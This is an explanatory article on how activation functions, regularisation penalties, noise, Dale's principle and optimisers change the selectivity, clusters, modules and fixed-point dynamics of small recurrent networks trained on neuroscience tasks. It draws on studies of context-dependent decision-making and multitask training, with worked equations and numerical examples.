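# How regularisation, activation functions and training regime change apparent structure in small recurrent networks

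## What is structure in a small recurrent network, and why does the task not fix it?

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple computing units that feed back on one another, so the network's state at one moment depends on its state the moment before. Computational neuroscientists train small recurrent networks, with tens to a few hundred units, on tasks borrowed from animal experiments. They then look for structure inside the trained network, hoping to explain how a brain performs the same task. This structure can include units that respond to only one thing, groups of units active in the same tasks, densely wired modules, and stable states that can hold a memory.

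Two networks that differ only in one setting, such as the curve that turns a unit's input into its output, may perform a task equally well while one shows tidy groups of units and the other shows none. Anyone who trained only the network with groups would probably attribute them to the task. Song, Yang and Wang (2016) made the general point in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that training can yield several networks with the same performance but substantially different connections and dynamics, and that the constraints and penalties in the training procedure strongly affect which one a researcher gets.

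A network's parameters are the quantities that training adjusts, such as connection strengths. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, reserve the word hyperparameters for quantities the modeller sets by hand, such as the learning rate. Settings are all the modeller's choices except the task: the activation function, the penalties, the noise, the initial weights, the optimiser and the number of units.

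### The network and its training loss

The rate network that Song and colleagues train is typical. Each of its N units has a summed input x and an activity r, which stands for the firing rate of one neuron or the average of a group of similar ones. Time runs in short steps, and at step t

xₜ = (1 − α) xₜ₋₁ + α (W rₜ₋₁ + B uₜ) + σ√(2α) ξₜ

rₜ = f(xₜ)

zₜ = C rₜ

Here xₜ and rₜ are lists of N numbers, one per unit. The external input uₜ reaches the units through the input weights B. The recurrent weights W connect the units to each other, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The readout weights C combine the activities into the output zₜ. The list ξₜ holds fresh random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the strength of this noise. The number α is the length of a time step divided by the time constant of the units. Song and colleagues train with steps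 of 20 milliseconds and, in most tasks, a time constant of 100 milliseconds, so α is 0.2 and a unit keeps four fifths of its summed input from one step to the next. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary recurrent network of machine learning.

The curve f is the activation function. Song and colleagues use ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU. Two other common choices are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and the sigmoid, which flattens out at 0 and 1.

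Training changes W, B and C in small steps so as to lower a loss, a single number that adds up everything the researcher wants to keep small. A common form is

L = ⟨|zₜ − yₜ|²⟩ + λ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² + β ⟨|rₜ|²⟩

The first term, the task term, is the squared distance between the output zₜ and the correct output yₜ, averaged over trials and time steps (the angle brackets). The second, the weight penalty, penalises strong connections. The third, the activity penalty, penalises large unit outputs, and many researchers interpret it as the energy used in firing. λ and β set the strength of the two penalties, and a value of zero switches the corresponding penalty off. The weight penalty above is squared, or L2. An L1 penalty instead adds up the absolute values |Wᵢⱼ|, which tends to push many weights to zero and keep a few large ones. Researchers can penalise B and C in the same way. The framework of Song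 and colleagues includes an L1 penalty on the recurrent weights and a squared penalty on activity.

The activities enter the task term only through the readout C rₜ. Two networks whose units behave quite differently therefore have the same task error whenever their readouts produce the same output. Researchers often constrain the network even less by counting the error only at the end of a trial, so that the training target specifies the final decision but not how the network reaches it.

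### A running example: deciding in context

Much of the work on trained recurrent networks uses one task, context-dependent decision-making. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, taught it to two macaque monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a cloud of moving red and green dots and a cue to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters varied the strength of the motion and colour evidence independently, so the correct answers for the same cloud could be opposite under the two cues, and a monkey that ignored the cue would often be wrong.

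Mante and colleagues reduced this to four inputs and one output for the network. One input carries noisy motion evidence, drawn at every time step around a mean that is positive for one choice and negative for the other. Another carries colour evidence in the same form. Two context inputs, each 0 or 1, replace the cue. At the end of the stimulus, the output should be +1 or −1, depending only on the sign of the relevant evidence. To solve the task, a network has to add up the noisy relevant evidence over time and keep the irrelevant evidence out of the sum. Song and colleagues trained a 150-unit version with 120 excitatory and 30 inhibitory units.

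The task is small enough for a researcher to analyse a trained network completely, but several internal arrangements could plausibly solve it. One group of units might handle motion and another colour, with the context inputs silencing whichever group is irrelevant. Alternatively, every unit might carry a mixture of motion, colour and context signals.

### What researchers measure

The simplest measurements concern single units. Selectivity is the way a unit's activity depends on the task variables. For a choice between two options Song and colleagues use the index

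d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the unit's activity on trials that end in choice 1, and m₂ and v₂ are the same for choice 2. A d′ of zero means that the unit's mean activity does not distinguish the choices. Where there are several variables, researchers usually fit the activity of each unit as a weighted sum of choice, motion, colour and context and read off the weights. A unit with sizeable weights on several of them has mixed selectivity. Most of the prefrontal neurons that Mante and colleagues recorded were of this sort: neurons that followed a single variable did occur, but as part of a continuum and not as a separate class.

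A functional cluster is a group of units that are active in the same tasks or respond to the same variables. To find clusters, a researcher computes each unit's task variance, which is how much its activity varies across the trials of a task. Dividing a unit's task variances by the largest of them gives a profile with one number per task, and a clustering algorithm then groups units with similar profiles. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies this method to five tasks using k-means, which splits the units into k groups around k averages. It picks the k between 2 and 20 with the best silhouette score (a measure of how much closer units lie to their own group than to the nearest other one). In a representative network, the best k was 3 for the excitatory units and 2 for the inhibitory ones. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*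 splits each task into periods, such as stimulus and memory delay, and builds the profiles from those, because a change of input during a trial can change what the network computes.

Algorithms of this kind return clusters whatever the data look like. If the search starts at k = 2, a best k of 2 could mean two clusters or one undivided population. A stricter approach is to test whether the units are clumped at all. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* gives each recorded neuron a response vector of 16 numbers (four trial types in four parts of the trial) and uses a test called ePAIRS to compare the spread of these vectors with that of a multivariate Gaussian, a smooth cloud without clumps. The vectors departed from the Gaussian in both medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex (p < 0.001).

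Functional clusters concern activity, structural modules concern wiring. A structural module is a group of units more densely connected to one another than to the rest, and the usual measure is the modularity score

Q = (1/S) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/S)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, normally the absolute weight averaged over both directions, kᵢ is the total strength of unit i's connections, and S is the sum of all Aᵢⱼ. The formula sums only over pairs in the same module, so Q is the share of connection strength inside modules minus the share expected if units connected at random in proportion to their totals. Two equal groups with no connections between them score 0.5. Researchers search for the division into modules that makes Q largest. Even random wiring gives a positive maximum, so a raw score means little without a comparison against shuffled weights.

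Clusters and modules can coincide. In a simpler decision task with 100 units, Song and colleagues sorted the units by d′ and found strong excitation between units with similar d′ and strong inhibition between units with different d′. A second network obeyed Dale's principle, so each unit only excited or only inhibited its targets. It started with every unit connected to every other, and after training the excitatory units for opposite choices sent each other fewer connections. The weight matrices they display show only the 25 most selective of the 100 units, which makes tidy structure easier to see.

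Population geometry treats the state of the whole network as one point in a space with an axis for each unit, so that a trial becomes a path through that space. Researchers then measure how many dimensions the paths occupy, how far apart the conditions lie, and the angles between the directions for different variables. Mante and colleagues pooled 1,402 single- and multi-unit recordings, kept the 12 directions along which the population varied most, and used regression inside that subspace to find four perpendicular axes, for choice, motion, colour and context. In one monkey, the motion and colour signals, which were mixed in most single neurons, separated cleanly on these axes. In the other monkey, the colour signal largely overlapped with the choice signal.

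Structure also includes the network's dynamics, such as its fixed points. A fixed point is a state that does not change while the input is constant. Setting xₜ equal to xₜ₋₁ in the update equation, without noise, gives x = W f(x) + B u. Close to a fixed point, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one, and the eigenvalues of that linear approximation determine whether small disturbances die out, persist or grow. The fixed point is an attractor if they all die out, and a saddle point if they die out in some directions and grow in others.

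Mante and colleagues found that, in each context, their trained network had a row of fixed points lying nearly on a line, with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. The position along the line records the evidence so far. A pulse of motion or colour knocks the state off the line, and the state then slides back. It lands further along the line if the pulse is relevant in that context, and about where it began if not. This happens because the state always slides back perpendicular to a direction in the state space that they call the selection vector, so a pulse moves the state along the line only to the extent that it points along that vector. The selection vector changes direction with the context. This is structure too, although no single unit has a special role in it.

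### Rotating a linear network

The reason why the task leaves so much of this open is easiest to see when f(x) = x, so that the units are linear and activity equals summed input. Take an orthogonal matrix R, which is to say a rotation or reflection of the state space, with RᵀR equal to the identity matrix I. (Many texts write Q for this matrix; R avoids a clash with the modularity score.) Build a new network with the weights

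W′ = RWRᵀ, B′ = RB, C′ = CRᵀ

and start it from the rotated initial state. Multiplying the old update equation by R gives

Rxₜ = (1 − α) Rxₜ₋₁ + α (RWRᵀ Rxₜ₋₁ + RB uₜ) + σ√(2α) Rξₜ

which is exactly the update equation of the new network with x′ = Rx as its state. The new output is C′x′ = CRᵀRx = Cx, the same as before. The match holds for every possible input, including inputs far outside the training range, so no behavioural test can tell the two networks apart.

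Any invertible matrix would preserve the output, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ. Rotations, unlike invertible matrices in general, also preserve the rest of the loss. The sum of squared weights in W is the trace of WᵀW, which equals the trace of RWᵀWRᵀ. The squared lengths of B and C do not change either. Total squared activity is the squared length of x, and rotations preserve lengths. The noise ξₜ has covariance I, and the rotated noise Rξₜ has covariance RIRᵀ = I, so its statistics are the same. The loss is therefore equal for every rotation of a solution, and with 100 units there are 4,950 independent angles of rotation.

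Plain gradient descent from random Gaussian weights does not favour any orientation either. The gradient rotates along with the weights, and a rotated Gaussian matrix has the same distribution as the original, so training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a solution.

Selectivity, functional clusters, structural modules and the score Q all depend on the axes of the state space, because each axis is a unit. Rotation changes all of them, but it preserves the number of dimensions that activity fills, the distances and angles between conditions, and the eigenvalues at each fixed point. So in such a linear network, neither the task nor squared penalties nor independent, equal noise can favour structure aligned with single units. The Gaussian cloud in the ePAIRS test can be read as approximately what a large population looks like after a random rotation.

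### Two units, in numbers

One example is a network of two linear units with α = 1 and no noise. Unit 1 receives input 1 and keeps 0.9 of its activity at each step. Unit 2 receives input 2 and keeps 0.5. Each unit drives its own output, so W has 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B and C are identity matrices. Each unit holds a memory of only its own input, and the memory in unit 1 decays more slowly.

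Now rotate by 45 degrees, with R = (1/√2) [1, −1; 1, 1], the semicolon separating the rows. The recurrent weights become

W′ = [0.7, 0.2; 0.2, 0.7]

and each input weight and readout weight becomes 0.71 or −0.71. A unit pulse on input 1 puts the original network in the state (1, 0), then (0.9, 0), then (0.81, 0). The rotated network passes through (0.71, 0.71), (0.64, 0.64) and (0.57, 0.57), and its readout turns these back into 1, 0.9 and 0.81 on output 1 and zero on output 2. A pulse on input 2 gives (−0.71, 0.71) and then (−0.35, 0.35). Both units now respond to both inputs, and nothing about either of them suggests a slow memory or a fast one.

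| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | the same | the same |
| Eigenvalues of W | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
| Sum of squared weights (W, B, C) | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Sum of absolute weights (W, B, C) | 5.40 | 7.46 |
| Modularity score Q, one unit per module | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Selectivity | one input per unit | mixed |

The L2 penalty is the same for both columns, but the L1 penalty is lower for the network with one job per unit.

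Adding a ReLU to the units has a more drastic effect. As long as the inputs are positive, the original network never produces negative activity, so the ReLU doesn't change it. In the rotated network, a pulse on input 2 should produce the state (−0.71, 0.71), but the ReLU cuts this to (0, 0.71), and the outputs are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. A constant extra input could fix this by raising unit 1 above zero, but it increases activity. If the two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average total squared activity on a single step is 0.67 in the original network and 1.17 in the rotated network with the extra input. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) use the same picture in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* to explain why non-negative firing combined with a penalty on energy use can push each neuron towards representing a single variable.

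### Which settings break the symmetry

Whittington and Dorrell describe biological details in general as breakers of symmetry. A limit on energy, in their account, removes the freedom to scale activity or weights up and down, and every form of it except the L2 kind also removes the freedom to rotate. That holds for penalties that add up a cost weight by weight or unit by unit. (A penalty on the singular values of W, which is rarer, would survive rotation as well.)

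An activation function f that acts on each unit separately breaks rotational symmetry because f(Rx) generally differs from R f(x) for a rotation R. The size of this effect depends on the range of the units' inputs. At an input of 0.1, tanh differs from a straight line by about a third of one per cent, so a tanh network with weak activity remains close to the symmetric case. ReLU has a kink at zero, so weak activity alone does not make it nearly linear, but a ReLU network is linear while all its units' inputs stay above zero.

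Some symmetries remain. Relabelling the units (a permutation) changes nothing in any of these networks unless some setting treats particular units differently. With tanh, flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). With ReLU, the same is true of multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number a and dividing its outgoing weights by a. (A connection from a unit to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so the two changes cancel and its weight stays the same.) Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the absolute weights and therefore the modularity score Q, so Q has no definite value for such a network until something else fixes the scale. A squared weight penalty fixes it, because the penalty is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. Noise of a fixed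 size also removes the freedom to rescale, because it disrupts smaller signals more.

Unlike the other penalties, penalties on wiring length give each unit a position and penalise connections between distant units more heavily, so swapping two units changes the penalty. Whittington and Dorrell note that this breaks permutation symmetry and encourages similarly tuned units to sit together. Dale's principle also divides the units into kinds that are not interchangeable with each other.

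The optimiser can favour some orientations of a linear network even though all of them have the same loss. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's own past gradients. If the gradient for the two weights from one input is (1, 0.1), Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, η. In the network rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.64, 0.78) and Adam again moves both weights by η, but this is a step of (1.41η, 0) in the original coordinates, so the two networks are no longer equivalent.

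| Setting, added to a linear network with squared penalties, equal independent noise and plain gradient descent | What rotation now changes | Symmetries that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | all rotations and reflections |
| tanh | the output | permutation, sign flip |
| ReLU | the output | permutation; positive rescaling if no penalty or noise fixes the scale |
| Softplus | the output | permutation |
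| L1 penalty on weights or activity | the loss | permutation, sign flip |
| Wiring-distance cost | the loss | sign flip |
| Dale's principle | whether the weights are allowed | permutation within excitatory and within inhibitory units |
| Adam | the path of training | permutation, sign flip |

Breaking rotational symmetry makes it possible for structure to align with single units, but does not guarantee that it will. Both tanh and ReLU break this symmetry, and the algebra alone does not determine which of them produces clusters, or how many. It does show that even a network "without constraints" usually treats the axes of single units as special. For example, the network that Song and colleagues trained without Dale's principle still had ReLU units, so its orderly pattern of excitation and inhibition arose in a system that already favoured those axes.

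Rotation preserves fixed points and geometry, but other settings can change both while performance stays good. To stop gradients from fading over long trials, Song and colleagues add a term to the loss, and they point out that it encourages a network to stay at the boundary between two attractors and so integrate evidence for longer. Recorded activity does not always identify the mechanism either. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys performing context-dependent integration. Models in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics did as well as models in which it subtly changed the inputs.

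Mante and colleagues found that the same task could produce different structures in their network. When they trained the same architecture without internal noise, and only on stimuli with strong evidence, it formed a saddle point instead of a line of fixed points, and the state moved quickly to one choice or the other. Because noise and stimuli changed together, their separate effects cannot be determined from this comparison. Both networks selected the relevant input by the same rule, using a context-dependent selection vector.

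## How does the activation function change unit selectivity, clusters and circuits?

In 2019, a group at New York University trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once and found that whether the units formed functional clusters depended more on the activation function than on any other setting they tried. The tasks included responding towards a stimulus or directly away from it, holding a stimulus in memory over a delay, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, judging whether two stimuli matched, and context-dependent decision-making. Training mixed the tasks at random, and rule inputs indicated the task on each trial.

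### Clusters in networks trained on 20 tasks

The group's standard network had 256 softplus units. They ran the trained network without noise on many stimuli and discarded units that barely varied in any task. They then used k-means to cluster the remaining units by their task-variance profiles, choosing k between 2 and 30 by silhouette score. An example network had about 15 clusters.

Silencing one of the clusters impaired performance on tasks that require a response away from the stimulus, and silencing either of two others impaired decisions about stimuli in one sensory modality.

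To compare two tasks A and B, the researchers used the index (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B), where V_A and V_B are a unit's task variances. The index is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. For the two contexts of context-dependent decision-making, most units of the softplus networks sat near −1, 0 or 1, forming one group for each context and one for both. Silencing the group for one context abolished performance in that context and left performance in the other intact. The rule input for each context strongly inhibited the other context's group. In tanh networks, the distribution of the index typically had a single narrow peak, because most units took part in both tasks to a similar degree.

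The group also multiplied the recorded activities by a random orthogonal matrix, a rotation that leaves a linear network's behaviour unchanged. The distributions of the index then looked clearly different, so the original preferences did line up with single units.

To find out which settings mattered, the group trained one network for each of the 256 combinations of these values:

| Setting | Values |
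|---|---|
| Activation function | softplus, ReLU, tanh, rectified tanh |
| Architecture | ordinary recurrent network, gated recurrent network |
| Initial recurrent weights | scaled identity matrix, random orthogonal matrix |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 |
| L1 penalty on activity | 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 |

Among the networks that learned every task, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the full range of the search. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters, while about 80% of the tanh and rectified tanh networks had two. Many of the networks with two may have had no clusters, because the search could not return fewer than two. The other settings had smaller effects, although stronger penalties might have had larger ones.

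The comparison can't fully separate the effect of saturation from that of gating. No ordinary recurrent network with tanh or rectified tanh units learned all 20 tasks, so every saturating network in the count is gated, meaning it has extra variables that control how quickly each unit changes and how much it influences the others. Architecture had little effect on the number of clusters among the softplus and ReLU networks. Gating is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but gating and saturation could still act together.

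Rectified tanh is the most informative of the four functions because it is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, and levels off at 1, like tanh. Rectified tanh networks resembled tanh networks rather than ReLU networks, which suggests that non-negative activity is not enough to produce clusters. The group concluded that clusters tend to form when the activation function does not saturate, but did not establish why.

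### Six architectures compared on three tasks

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, tested whether the activation function also changes the mechanism by which a network solves a task. They used ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, each with and without Dale's law, for six architectures in total. For each task they trained 100 networks of 100 units per architecture and analysed the best-performing 50. The other 50 gave similar results.

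Their networks follow

τ dy/dt = −y + f(W y + B u)

plus noise, where y is the list of activities and τ is the time constant. The function f acts on the total input to each unit, so the activity of a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1. The sigmoid is a steep one, 1/(1 + e^(−7.5x)).

One of the three tasks was context-dependent decision-making, in which each modality had two input channels, one for each choice. Evidence of strength c, between −1 and 1, entered these channels as (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. In another task, the network had to respond after a go cue only if a number between 0 and 1 was above 0.5. In the third, it had to reproduce a briefly presented number after a delay.

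The researchers used a squared activity penalty for every architecture, with a strength of 0.5 in the first two tasks. In the memory task, they trained without the penalty at first and then added it with a strength of 0.3. For every architecture, they also kept all input and readout weights non-negative, with or without Dale's law.

In context-dependent decision-making, the architectures differed in the following ways:

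| | ReLU and sigmoid networks | tanh networks | Difference without learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population trajectories | stay near the origin until the stimulus arrives, then spread out in a butterfly shape | separate by context at once, then spread into two sheets | present, but smaller |
| Unit selectivity | a cross, with units all along its arms | a large central mass and a few distant units | present, but smaller |
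| Fixed points | within each context, stable points bunched at the two choices with unstable points between them | spread almost evenly over one sheet per context | largely absent |

Tolmachev and Engel aligned each pair of networks as closely as a linear transformation allowed before measuring the distance between them, and tanh networks still lay far from the other two kinds. The difference in trajectories therefore cannot come from a rotation of the state space. The choice of activation function changes both the population geometry and its alignment with single units.

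The cross in the selectivity plot is also weaker evidence for clusters than it looks. Its arms are continuous, so the units share a few preferred directions but do not fall into separate clumps. The cross shows how units respond within one task, whereas the 20-task experiment compared their involvement across tasks. Tolmachev and Engel still consider their result consistent with earlier reports of fewer clusters in tanh networks, including *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*.

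### Some of the difference exists before training

The last column of the table comes from two controls. In the first, Tolmachev and Engel shuffled the weights of trained networks by permuting each unit's input weights among the input channels and its outgoing recurrent weights among its targets, leaving self-connections in place. In the second, they analysed networks with random initial weights.

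Trajectories and selectivity already differed between activation functions in both controls, and training amplified the difference. This is expected from the shapes of the functions. A tanh unit with random weights has positive or negative output depending on its input, whereas a ReLU unit outputs zero for every stimulus that leaves its input negative. Researchers therefore can't attribute all of the sharper selectivity in a trained ReLU network to learning, let alone to the task.

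The fixed points are better evidence that the networks learned different solutions, because the fixed points differed between architectures only with the trained weights. In the shuffled and random networks, they mostly reflected the inputs, which were the same for every architecture.

In the other two tasks, tanh networks again formed their own groups on every measure. Tolmachev and Engel describe the sigmoid networks in their results as consistently closer to ReLU than to tanh networks, but write in their discussion that these networks were often equally far from both. They conclude that the similarity of two activation functions depends on the task.

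Dale's law had a smaller effect than the activation function. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, imposing it made trajectories group more clearly by context and choice, and unit selectivity varied less. In tanh networks it changed almost nothing. Dale's law fixes the sign of a unit's outgoing weights, but a tanh unit's activity can be positive or negative, so the same unit can both excite and inhibit its targets. The constraint therefore does not create excitatory and inhibitory units in the biological sense in tanh networks.

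### How to infer a small circuit from a large network

Different geometry need not mean a different mechanism. To compare mechanisms, Tolmachev and Engel used a method from Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. The method looks for a small recurrent network, the latent circuit, whose activity reproduces that of the large one. If x is the activity of the circuit's n nodes and y the activity of the N units, the model is

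y ≈ Q x

τ dx/dt = −x + f(w x + b u)

z = c x

where z is the task output. The matrix Q has N rows and n columns, which are perpendicular and of length 1. Each column shows how strongly one node appears in every unit of the large network. A unit with mixed selectivity is then simply a unit in which several nodes appear. The fitting procedure adjusts Q, w, b and c together so that the circuit matches the recorded activity and also performs the task.

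The circuit for context-dependent decision-making has eight nodes: two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Each input channel reaches only one node, so each node's role is known and a researcher can read the mechanism from the connections w.

Langdon and Engel first applied this method to a ReLU network with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units. The latent circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity on test data. Its context nodes inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature, so only the relevant feature reached the choice nodes. Because a good fit does not prove that the circuit is right, they then tested it by changing the large network's weights. Changing the connection from node j to node i in the latent circuit corresponds to adding a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to the large network's recurrent weights, where qᵢ is column i of Q. These changes affected behaviour as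 the latent circuit predicted.

The latent circuit's weights, w, are related to the full network's weights, W, by QᵀWQ = w. Langdon and Engel derive this relation from the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, which sigmoid and tanh networks are not. In those networks, the latent circuit describes the activity, but its link to the weights is less direct.

In their study of six architectures, Tolmachev and Engel gave each latent circuit the same activation function as the network it described. They fitted circuits to the ten best networks of each architecture, starting at least 30 times from random values and keeping the best fit. The circuits reproduced the networks' outputs well, with R² between 95% and 97%, but matched their activity less closely. Average R² for activity was 81% with Dale's law and 71% without it for ReLU networks, 81% and 75% for sigmoid, and 92% and 89% for tanh.

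### Two ways to ignore a stimulus

The circuits for ReLU and sigmoid networks worked by inhibition, as in the earlier ReLU network. In the motion context, the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes, which then stay close to zero, while the motion nodes can still respond and drive the choice. In the softplus networks trained on 20 tasks, each rule input similarly silenced the group of units for the other context.

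In tanh networks, context acts on both sets of sensory nodes. During a motion trial:

1. The context node pushes the colour nodes up to about +1 and the motion nodes down to about −1, where the tanh curve is nearly flat.
2. Before the stimulus arrives, the positive and negative activities cancel at the output, which stays at zero.
3. Motion evidence raises the input to a motion node and moves it onto the steep part of the curve. Its activity rises, the cancellation fails, and the output moves towards that choice.
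4. Colour evidence raises the input to a colour node that is already near its maximum. Its activity barely changes, and neither does the output.

The two circuits give the same answers on the training stimuli but should respond differently to a much stronger irrelevant stimulus. A toy version with invented weights shows why. Context subtracts 1 from the input of an irrelevant ReLU node, while an irrelevant tanh node receives three times the stimulus plus 3 from context. The stimulus u ranges from 0 to 1 in training.

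| Irrelevant stimulus u | ReLU node, max(0, u − 1) | tanh node, tanh(3u + 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 1, the edge of the training range | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.000 |

A strong enough stimulus overcomes a fixed amount of inhibition, but it only pushes a saturated node further into saturation. When Tolmachev and Engel presented irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training, the stimuli began to affect the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks, but not those of tanh networks.

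This test matters because it does not rely on the quality of the fit. If the inferred circuits were artefacts of fitting each network with its own activation function, we would have no reason to expect their predictions about new stimuli to be correct. The sigmoid result also shows that a ceiling on activity does not by itself protect a network. Sigmoid units have a ceiling too, but the irrelevant nodes were near their minimum activity, so a strong stimulus could still raise it.

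The protection in the tanh networks also depends on the input weights and stimulus channels being non-negative, which means that evidence can only raise a sensory node's activity. In the toy circuit, a stimulus of −1 would lower the irrelevant tanh node from 0.995 to 0 and change the output greatly. A tanh network with unrestricted input weights might need a different solution.

Tolmachev and Engel argue that the ReLU and sigmoid networks behave more like people, who make more errors when a strong irrelevant stimulus conflicts with the relevant one, as when the word "red" appears in blue ink. This is some evidence against the tanh circuit as a model of the brain, but many mechanisms other than inhibition would also allow a strong distractor to cause errors.

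Langdon and Engel report suppression of irrelevant stimuli in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. But they fitted those recordings with ReLU nodes, which have no upper limit and so could not have represented the tanh solution. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had found little suppression, which Langdon and Engel attribute to methods that measure correlations with task variables but not how those variables interact. The trained networks also differ in activation function, since Mante and colleagues used tanh units and Langdon and Engel used ReLU.

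### Where a unit can be silent and unresponsive

The slopes of the activation functions suggest why tanh networks use a different circuit. A unit passes on a small change in its input in proportion to the slope of f at its current state. To block a stimulus, it has to sit where the slope is close to zero. In terms of the unit's activity y:

| Activation function | Slope | Activity at which the unit blocks its input | Squared activity there |
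|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 if the input is negative, 1 if it is positive | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid used here | 7.5 y(1 − y) | near 0 or near 1 | near 0 or near 1 |
| tanh | 1 − y² | near −1 or near 1 | near 1 |

A ReLU unit can be silent and unresponsive at the same time. A tanh unit cannot, because its slope is steepest at zero activity. It can block a stimulus only by being strongly active, which is also where an activity penalty is largest. Blocking a stimulus therefore increases the penalty in a tanh network but need not do so in a ReLU network.

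A sigmoid unit could either fall silent or saturate at the top of its curve. The activity penalty penalises the silent state less, which may be why sigmoid networks ended up with the ReLU-like circuit. Tolmachev and Engel did not vary the penalty in context-dependent decision-making, so their results on activation functions apply to networks trained with it. Without the penalty, sigmoid networks could conceivably have used saturation instead.

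The shape of the activation function also determines what a single unit can store. Tolmachev and Engel give the example of the three-bit flip-flop task, in which brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three inputs set three outputs, and each output must hold its value until the next pulse on its own input. A tanh network can solve this task with three units, one per bit.

A single unit with activation function f that excites itself with weight a has a fixed point wherever its output y satisfies y = f(ay). For tanh with a = 2, this happens at 0 and at about ±0.96. The slope of tanh(2y) is 2 at zero, so small disturbances grow. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so small disturbances die out. The unit therefore has two stable states, and a large enough input pulse moves it from one to the other.

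With a ReLU unit and a constant input h, the fixed-point condition becomes y = max(0, ay + h). If a is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and it is stable. If a is greater than 1 and h is negative, there is a stable fixed point at zero and an unstable one at −h/(a − 1), above which activity grows without limit. If a is exactly 1 and h is zero, every non-negative activity is a fixed point, but noise makes the stored value drift. So one ReLU unit cannot have the two stable fixed points it would need to hold a bit.

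Two ReLU units can store one bit if each receives a constant input of 1 and inhibits the other with weight −2. When the first unit is at 1, the second receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays at zero, which leaves the first at 1. The reverse state is stable for the same reason. This pair uses a separate unit for each value of the bit, whereas a single tanh unit represents both values by its sign. The ReLU units would therefore look more selective, although both circuits store the same information.

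The sigmoid again falls between the two. With a self-connection of 1 and a constant input of −0.5, the steep sigmoid has stable states at about 0.03 and 0.97. One unit can therefore store one bit, but its output is near zero for one of the two values.

### Saturation or sign? Evidence from feedforward networks

The two sets of results from recurrent networks conflict on which feature of tanh matters. In the 20-task networks, rectified tanh, which is non-negative but saturates, behaved like tanh, suggesting that saturation matters. In context-dependent decision-making, the sigmoid, which is also non-negative and saturating, behaved like ReLU, suggesting that tanh's negative outputs matter instead.

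Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, studied this question in feedforward networks, which have no loops. Their simplest network had one hidden layer and learned to sort four random groups of inputs into two classes of two groups each. To measure geometry, they computed the similarities between hidden responses to different inputs and compared them with the similarities between the class labels and between the raw inputs. Tanh and ReLU networks both performed the task well. The tanh hidden layers came to resemble the labels, while the ReLU layers kept more of the inputs' own structure, including differences between two groups in the same class.

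The explanation lies in the training step. If the readout weights stay fixed, the change in a hidden unit's input weights w is proportional to

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is an input, εᵢ is the output error on that input multiplied by the unit's readout weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. The slope decides how much each input contributes.

Suppose a unit's readout weight favours a class with two inputs, and the unit's total input is 1.5 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The slopes of ReLU at these values are 1 and 0, so only the first input changes the weights, and the unit's existing preference for it grows. The slopes of tanh are 0.18 and 0.96, so the second input contributes about five times as much to the weight change as the first. The unit's response to the second input increases until the unit responds to the class as a whole. ReLU units therefore tend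 to exaggerate their initial preferences, while tanh units tend to even them out.

Alleman and colleagues separated the effects of saturation and sign by training networks with a ReLU capped at 1, which saturates at both ends but never gives negative outputs. These networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU sideways, so that it was linear around zero, made the hidden layer only modestly more like the labels. In these networks, saturation at both ends matters much more than whether outputs can be negative.

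This fits the result for rectified tanh and plausibly explains the clusters. A unit without an upper limit can keep strengthening its response to whatever it first preferred, which could be one family of tasks in a network with many tasks. The activity penalty may have kept most units in the sigmoid networks well below their ceiling. The lower part of a sigmoid curve looks much like softplus, so these networks would hardly saturate. Training sigmoid networks with and without the penalty would test this.

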